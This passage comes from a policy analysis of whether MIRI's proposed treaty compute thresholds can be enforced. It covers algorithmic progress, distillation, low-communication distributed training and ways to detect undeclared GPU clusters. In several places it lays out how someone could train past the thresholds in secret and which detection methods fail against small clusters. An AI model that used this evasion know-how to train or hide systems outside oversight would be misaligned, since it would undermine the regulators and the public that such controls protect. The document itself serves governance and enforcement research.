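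These models have also overtaken MIRI's two reference models. When gpt-oss-120B was released in August 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked it below DeepSeek-R1, and both below Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 39 points and Qwen3 235B scored 30. The two K2-Horizon models score higher than Gemma, and each used between a seventh and a quarter as much compute as the reference models.

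The 36B-A4B model does best at tasks that involve taking actions. IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* compares it with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters:

| Test | K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 58.6% | 53.9% |
| Using tools in banking tasks | 26.8% | 14.2% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 80.8% | 86.7% |
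| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.2% | 28.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 18.8% | 22.6% |

Small models tend to be weak on facts because they have fewer parameters to store them in. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B were far behind GPT-5 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, although their overall scores were similar to GPT-5's. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be wider than the gap in scores.

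The best open models are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Some strong open models are also small. Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, equal to GPT-5.6 Luna, a much more recent OpenAI model than GPT-5 (Willison, 2026). Alibaba probably used well over 10^24 FLOP to train it, since a dense model of this size passes that threshold after only 6.2 trillion tokens.

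Today, someone who secretly trained a model from scratch with 10^24 FLOP would get a worse model than those they could download for free. The threshold matters more for what the same compute could train later, and for what people can do with the models they have already downloaded.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given level of capability takes less compute over time. If methods improve threefold, a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP using the old methods. Despite the name, the measured gains also include better training data.

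Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate the rate. Researchers can choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model that predicts capability from compute and release date. Both methods need many models with known compute and comparable test scores, but developers often don't publish their compute.

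In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given pre-training performance halved about every eight months, which they round to a 3× improvement a year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2–6× a year, taken from a 2024 study.

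Newer estimates use more recent models and different measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) fits lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models and separates the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete.

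| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate, pre-training only | 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | about 3.5× | |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20× | 2–200× |

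The figure for Mertens and colleagues converts their result, a 7.5-fold improvement over about 20 months, to a yearly rate.

### Why the estimates differ

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can learn from stronger models and train on their outputs. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. In MIRI's data, the median across capability levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average that relied on the author's judgement gave the 60× in the title.

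A few inefficient models can distort such estimates. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million times in a year. One objection to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong was that inefficient models such as Grok 3 drove the result. The author replied that three capability levels without these models still showed improvements of 17–26× a year.

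Developers also differ in skill, so a model may be more efficient because a more skilled developer trained it, rather than because it was trained later. Epoch AI cites an argument that ignoring these differences could make its 2024 estimate as much as nine times too high, but the estimate could also be too low.

Another explanation is that some methods help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without a set of innovations. Together, these gave less than a tenfold gain, against an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. But the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, from about 8× at one level of prediction error to 29× at a lower one. In their reconstruction, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the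 gains on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gains amount to a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years.

If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from training ever larger models with a few good methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists rates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier for pre-training. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also did not test better data or post-training, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the recent progress. For example, about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data were synthetic.

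Until a treaty takes effect, the faster catch-up rates probably apply to someone planning to evade it. After that, the slower rates would become more plausible, because research would be restricted and nobody could legally train stronger models to learn from.

### What 10^24 FLOP will buy later

At 3× a year, methods improve ninefold in two years. A run of 10^24 FLOP then produces a model as good as one that previously took 9 × 10^24, and 16 chips do the work of 144. The outcome is very sensitive to the rate:

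| Progress per year | After two years, 10^24 FLOP is worth | 16 chips do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.25 × 10^24 | 36 |
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 10× | 10^26 | 1,600 |

The owner could also use the improvement to finish sooner. After two years of improvement at 3× a year, matching a present-day model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in 81 days at MIRI's assumed speed, or in about 110 days at the speed dense models reach in practice.

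This is why MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as training. To keep undeclared clusters from producing more capable models over time, the authorities would have to cut the allowance by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years. After three and a half to five years, the allowance would match the speed of a single home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

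Progress can come in jumps, which could make a threshold obsolete with little warning. In the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone accounts for a 7.2-fold gain, about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, in which case limits on chips would hardly matter.

Restrictions on research would be hard to verify. But Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful. Barnett warns that some of these people might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that controls on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems can do the research.

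A cap on compute may itself slow research if the best methods show their value only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective. This supports MIRI's approach of combining the two restrictions.

### Improving a model that already exists

MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop people from greatly improving strong models they have already downloaded. But 16 H100s can reach it in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions, or just over three months in practice, so limiting clusters to that size offers little protection.

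A good deal of useful training also fits below the limit. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 520 billion tokens. The makers of K2-Horizon fine-tuned their largest model, which has about 24 billion active parameters, on 330 billion tokens. That took 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the limit, not counting the reinforcement learning they also used.

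Such training can improve a model far more than the compute it uses would suggest. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training methods usually give the same benefit as 5 to 30 times more training compute. The first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through problems at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as if they had used ten times more training compute. Today's open models already have most of these gains, though, so an evader would need new methods, better data or a narrower goal to improve on them. Limited memory also makes it hard for a 16-chip cluster to retrain the largest open models in full.

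### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model benefits from the stronger model's compute, which does not count toward the new model's total. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using only 3% of BERT's training compute.

Generating the training text also takes compute. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so one with 30 billion active parameters would need 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. That is nearly as much as the pre-training of K2-Horizon 36B-A4B took. MIRI's training limits do not clearly cover this computation, and Barnett's version of the treaty regime would still let people run existing models, which is all that generating the text requires.

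As Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not by itself advance the frontier. If a treaty had stopped frontier training, an evader could use distillation to approach the best existing models but would need something else to surpass them.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model compute for longer. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 without extended reasoning and 42 with it, while generating about four times as many tokens. Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, has the same training compute at every reasoning setting but scores from 262 to 303 on the Progress Index depending on the setting. That 41-point range is more than twice the gap between K2-Horizon 7B and 36B-A4B.

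A small cluster is well suited to running models. Qwen3.5 27B fits on one H100. According to Barnett, the parameters of the largest leading open models take up about 1 TB, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 GB of memory, can just hold them. Barnett suggests that authorities might have to monitor how people run models if longer reasoning makes the models dangerous, but that this much reasoning might also require clusters large enough to be monitored already.

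### Is compute a good measure of risk?

In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue that compute thresholds are not based on the harm a model can do. A small model trained on the right data can beat a much larger general one at a particular task. In one of their examples, a model with 170 million parameters outlined objects in images more accurately than a Google model with 3 billion (81.7 against 73.4 on a standard measure). Such a model could have military uses and would fall far below any threshold.

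They also point out that image classifiers became more accurate within a year while needing 42% fewer operations. That figure is for processing one image rather than for training, so it is weaker evidence against training thresholds than it seems. Their point about specialised models is stronger, but it matters less for MIRI's treaty, which targets general systems that could lead to superintelligence.

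Mertens and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Among the best models, higher compute explains 80–90% of performance. A tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only about a third of the variation. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times the compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Compute is therefore a better guide to who is at the frontier than to what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do.

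Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and compute is an "available proxy". This is a good defence of the EU's rules, under which testing follows and the Commission can correct mistakes in either direction. It also works for declared training under MIRI's draft, where inspectors can examine a model and pause the run. It does not work for an undeclared cluster, because no inspectors are there to examine the model.

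Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a particularly dangerous model. They chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP because they expected models below it to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and they set it slightly below the compute of near-frontier models to leave a buffer for later algorithmic progress. Now, sixteen months after August 2025, keeping the same margin would require a threshold of about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP if that progress has been 3× a year, or less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP if it has been 10×. At the speeds dense models reach in practice, 16 H100s would pass the higher threshold in seven and a half months and the lower one in about six weeks.

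## Does linking several small clusters change the answer?

MIRI's two-year estimate for 10^24 FLOP applies to a single cluster of 16 H100s. Several clusters training the same model would finish sooner, and if they lost little efficiency, the training time would fall nearly in proportion to the number of clusters. Until a few years ago, training across clusters required links about as fast as those inside a data centre. Researchers have since found ways to train one model over ordinary internet connections, and in 2026 the largest open project of this kind reached about half of MIRI's Strict Threshold.

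### Why training needs fast links

In standard training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of every batch of text. Before starting the next batch, the groups exchange gradients and average them, so that all the copies change in the same way. Chips typically update each other several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

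Each exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. Sending and receiving one 32-bit number per parameter would take:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

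Training the model takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years.

### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training lets the copies drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known version at Google DeepMind. Every group starts from the same shared model and trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for hundreds of steps. It then works out how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round. In the simplest version, the groups average these changes and add the average to the shared model:

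new shared model = old shared model + average of the groups' changes

DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. All the groups then copy the new shared model and start another round. With 500 steps per round, they communicate 500 times less than in standard training.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. The table gives their main results for a 150-million-parameter model. Lower perplexity is better.

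| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight groups, exchanging at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight groups, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One group, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

With eight groups, DiLoCo produced a better model than standard training, even though its groups rarely communicated. A single group doing all the work produced the best model but took eight times as long. Linking clusters therefore saves a lot of time but gives a somewhat worse model.

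Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) later tested larger models in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitting curves to predict how DiLoCo's results change with model size. They checked the predictions on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, where DiLoCo beat standard training with over 100 times less communication, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025). DiLoCo usually beat standard training even with a single group, so part of its advantage comes from the extra update step, not from linking clusters.

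The original method still sends the whole model at once, and the groups wait until this finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that sends one piece of the model at a time while training continues. According to Epoch AI, doing this and sending the numbers in fewer bits takes about 100 times less bandwidth than standard training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google in which the groups do not wait for each other. The researchers trained dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight groups and found that they matched standard training. In the longest test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% with standard training. That run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is three times MIRI's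 Monitored Threshold but only 3% of its Strict Threshold. The method also worked when groups failed partway through or used different generations of chips.

Other recent results are less favourable. The method in *AutoLoCo* (2026) needed 73 exchanges, compared with 100 for DiLoCo, and ended with a slightly lower loss (2.784 against 2.802). Standard training did better than both, reaching 2.723. A 2–3% gap in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, and benchmark scores like Google's may be too noisy to show it.

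### What adding groups costs

Training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Douillard and colleagues varied the number of groups while keeping the steps per group fixed. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

*DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) explains one reason. If the total amount of text stays the same, adding groups means each group takes fewer steps. Each group still calculates its steps from a small sample of text, which introduces random error. Larger steps would make up for taking fewer of them but would also amplify that error, so no single step size solves both problems.

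The best settings also change with the size of the model and the number of groups, and searching for them on a large model takes a lot of compute. Jovanović and colleagues developed rules for transferring settings from a small model. On a model with 823 million parameters and four groups, their rules gave a loss 8.1% lower than that of a baseline that nobody had retuned for the larger size. A team that gets the settings wrong could therefore waste much of the compute it gains by linking clusters.

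Epoch AI estimates from the 2025 scaling study that eight groups need 1.5 times as much training compute as one group for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a network of 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as a single cluster. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. Douillard and colleagues stopped at 64 groups with a tiny model, and the largest open pre-training run has combined at most 20 groups at a time, so the true figure for thousands of groups could be much larger or smaller.

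### The largest open projects

Several organisations have trained models over the internet and published the results. The compute figures below come from the 6 × N × D formula.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
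| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A blockchain system scored each participant's updates, rejected poor ones and paid for useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with an average of 16.9 groups contributing to each round. The groups sent only the largest changes and rounded them heavily, which shrank the updates more than 146-fold. They trained for 20 minutes between exchanges of about 70 seconds, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The chips used for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, were training about 82% of the time.

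The finished model performs about as well as older models of similar size from ordinary data centres:

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

Llama 2 70B took nearly twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, but it dates from 2023, and better training data may have helped the newer model. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of training over the internet on performance. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but seems old-fashioned now. The team extended the training schedule because participation was lower than planned, and they had to reduce the size of the shared updates when progress stalled late in the run.

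In Covenant-72B, every group held a full copy of the model, so the group with the least memory limited the model's size. Orion-100B avoided this by splitting one copy into 16 parts on separate chips. The chips had to pass intermediate results to each other during every training step, which takes far more communication. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the project compressed these results 64-fold and trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre. Cruz works for the developer, Macrocosmos, which stopped the run after two days to save money. The run shows that the method can run at this size, but it used less than a thousandth of the compute in the Strict Threshold, so it gives little evidence of how good a fully trained model would be. The company 0G has also tested its own framework on a model with 107 billion parameters, but it did not produce a finished model.

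Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because much of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from. Computers can do this separately, using a copy of the model that is a few updates old. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 computers generated answers for INTELLECT-2, which post-trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This makes MIRI's post-training limit harder to enforce.

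### How far it could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. These runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than those at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will do so before 2030. Bandwidth is not its main reason, because better compression and scheduling could make much larger runs possible, though nobody has tested all the techniques together at scale.

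The harder problem is getting enough chips. Epoch AI uses two existing networks to gauge how large a volunteer or commercial project could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A training network of that speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

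These comparisons concern open projects that can recruit participants publicly. Someone trying to hide a training run would find it much harder to gather that much hardware.

### What this means for thresholds

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that spread training over several data centres and communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. The first case changes little for regulators. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, each of which would still be enormous. A network of small clusters is different because no single cluster has to look important.

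Linking clusters does not change what the law requires, because the thresholds apply to the whole training run and MIRI's draft treats networked chips as one cluster. It does make the thresholds harder to enforce. INTELLECT-1's groups were each smaller than MIRI's cluster limit, but together they used six times the compute of the Monitored Threshold. Rahman modelled training across linked clusters in May 2026 and found that limits on cluster speed alone are not enough to enforce the thresholds.

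### A memory limit and chip tracking

MIRI's researchers had expected slow connections to prevent this kind of evasion. In April 2026, they added the 1,280 GB memory limit to the draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on small clusters and multiplies the number of clusters needed by five. A larger operation is also more likely to attract attention. Both estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

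A memory limit helps because every group normally has to hold the whole model, and because it allows fewer of the newer chips in each group. But it constrains very large runs more than those just above the Strict Threshold. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters, close to the 91 billion that would make best use of 10^24 FLOP. For 10^26 FLOP, the best size is about 910 billion parameters, which would need more than 11 times the permitted memory. A developer could train a smaller model for longer, which would achieve less with the same compute, or split the model between groups, which would require much more communication.

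The limit also affects people who don't intend to train anything. Running the largest open models takes about 1 TB of memory, so a stricter limit would require more of the people who run them to declare their hardware.

Tracking the chips themselves avoids the problem of cluster size. Under MIRI's draft, governments would locate most existing AI chips when the agreement began and keep records of where they went. Splitting a large stock of chips into small groups would then do much less to hide them, because the authorities would already know they existed. Tracking would not cover chips missing from the records at the start.

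## Would an undeclared small cluster be found before it finished?

Sixteen H100s need two to three years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the authorities would have that long to find them. Their best lead would be electricity use, because the cluster would continuously draw about as much power as 20 American homes. Most other detection methods work well on large data centres but poorly on a cluster of two servers.

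An undeclared cluster of 17 or more H100s would violate MIRI's draft agreement, which lets an owner keep up to 16 undeclared. If an inspector found 16 or fewer, they would still have to work out whether the owner had used the chips to train a model beyond one of the thresholds.

### How much size matters

Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search may become "quite difficult" below 100. They say enforcing the limit at 16 chips is "likely to be challenging", and they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. The table lists these judgements alongside MIRI's schedule for registering clusters once the agreement begins.

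| H100-equivalents | MIRI's judgement | Registered by | Time to 10^24 FLOP at MIRI's assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |

For clusters of fewer than 100,000 chips, the deadlines almost match the training times, so if the search went to plan, the authorities would register a cluster at about the time it could complete a prohibited run. The schedule also allows more time than the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit.

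Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar view after comparing eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide enforcement into tracking new chips, monitoring declared chips and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the last of these fails first as clusters shrink. They think authorities could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect. The 10,000 figure is based on a single open study of satellite images, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

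### Sales records and registers

Owners would have to report clusters above the limit, and the authorities would start the search by comparing these reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. Each country would keep a register of its declared clusters, with their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

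Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips and leave around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, and enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

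Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missing from the records. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The draft sets looser rules for chips outside large clusters. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent but would not have to register every chip. MIRI considered universal registration and left it out, partly because it expects few chips to remain unaccounted for once the large clusters are recorded. An order for 16 H100s would probably still appear in a distributor's records, but because the purchase would be legal, inspectors would have an address to check and no evidence of wrongdoing.

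New chips are much easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If authorities tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared facility, hidden clusters would have to use chips sold before the agreement.

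### Location checks on the chips

Authorities can also narrow down a chip's location with a delay-based check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s.

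This precision is enough to tell which country or region a chip is in, which is what export controls need. It does not show how many other chips are in the same room or what they are computing.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. They could use facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do this, but the industry association to which Nvidia belongs has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia already offers a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's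 *Media Monitor* (2026).

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Congress may attach it to the year-end defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including chip measures in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

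The Chip Security Act would do little to reveal a small cluster inside the United States. It covers chips destined for export, re-export or transfer within another country, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill also does not require kill switches, which could turn chips off remotely, or geofencing.

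Stronger checks would need new hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Part II* that chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace existing ones in frontier development. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and frontier developers would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace their older chips. Replacement would take even longer in small clusters, because 16 H100s can still perform 10^24 FLOP long after frontier developers have moved to better chips.

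A firmware update, which changes the low-level code on existing chips, would be faster but depend on the limited security those chips already have. MIRI rates this kind of tracking as somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing physical tampering and protecting chip owners' privacy among the problems that still need research.

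### Satellite and heat images

Data centres stand out from above mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, nearly all of which becomes heat. It typically has rows of cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual for a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. MIRI says large sites also have distinctive heat signatures and electrical substations.

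At 1,000 chips, the usual cooling equipment is an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. At 100 chips, Koopmanschap and Barten find no outward sign. They cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test set, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about a twentieth as much power as the smallest of those. Satellites are still valuable for checking on other countries because they can be used without permission, but they will not find a cluster this small.

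### A steady 26 kilowatts

Parshall asks whether electricity data could reveal such a cluster, which draws about 26 kW with cooling. Parshall considers a cluster behind a household meter very unlikely because it would draw more than 20 times the average American household's 1.2 kW and could take up half or more of the local transformer's capacity.

The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, and Parshall estimates that 943,000 of them, or 16%, use more than 25 kW on average. The pattern of use narrows the search much further. Engineers describe it with the load factor:

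load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Most businesses close at night, so a typical load factor is about 0.5. A cluster that trains around the clock has a load factor close to 1. Parshall looked for load factors above 0.9 among buildings that average at least 50 kW. Only six of 796 buildings with measured data had a load factor that high, and a model of the national building stock contained almost none.

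If the measured share of about 0.8% applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 addresses to visit. The true number could be quite different, because the measured buildings are not a random sample and are larger than the smallest candidates. Still, a list of 7,000 is manageable, since the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A cluster with its own meter would probably be on a list that inspectors could finish well within two years. Some ordinary businesses also run day and night, so a steady load is a reason to visit a building but doesn't prove that it contains a cluster.

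Parshall's assessment is more optimistic than earlier ones. MIRI rates electricity monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even a load of 100 kW is hard to pick out, because millions of commercial customers are of similar size. They focus mostly on how much electricity a cluster uses, while most of Parshall's gain comes from how steadily the cluster uses it. Parshall's case is convincing for the United States, where about 85% of commercial meters record use every hour or every 15 minutes. It would be weaker in a country with older meters, or where inspectors could not trust the utility's data.

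Authorities can also look for hidden loads without reading customers' meters. Electricity leaves local substations on about 200,000 lines called feeders, and instruments on these lines measure their customers' combined load. The power entering a branch of the grid must equal the power that customers use plus small losses, so an unexplained gap suggests an unrecorded load. Parshall tested this method with data from the campus of the California Institute of Technology. When a 26 kW load switched on, the signal was five to seven times the background noise, even during the day. However, the campus meters were more accurate than typical feeder instruments, and Parshall found no public data from typical instruments to repeat the test.

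### Utilities already find loads like this

Utilities have for years found cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines from their electricity use. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about seven times as much. Chelan County in Washington State found home cryptocurrency mines in 2018 by watching for sustained increases in use. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025.

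The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers in the early 2010s were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year from the utility BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that theft peaked at about 4,000 sites, which works out at an average of 24 kW each, almost the same as a 16-chip cluster uses. BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare feeder readings with customer meter readings, and cut annual theft by more than 80%.

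That success is encouraging, but it only partly carries over to undeclared clusters. Stolen electricity leaves a gap between what the utility supplies and what it bills. A cluster whose owner pays for power leaves no such gap, so it has to be recognised from its pattern of use. A utility can also count removing four-fifths of a problem as a success, but a ban on dangerous training might fail because of a single site.

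### Privacy and the law

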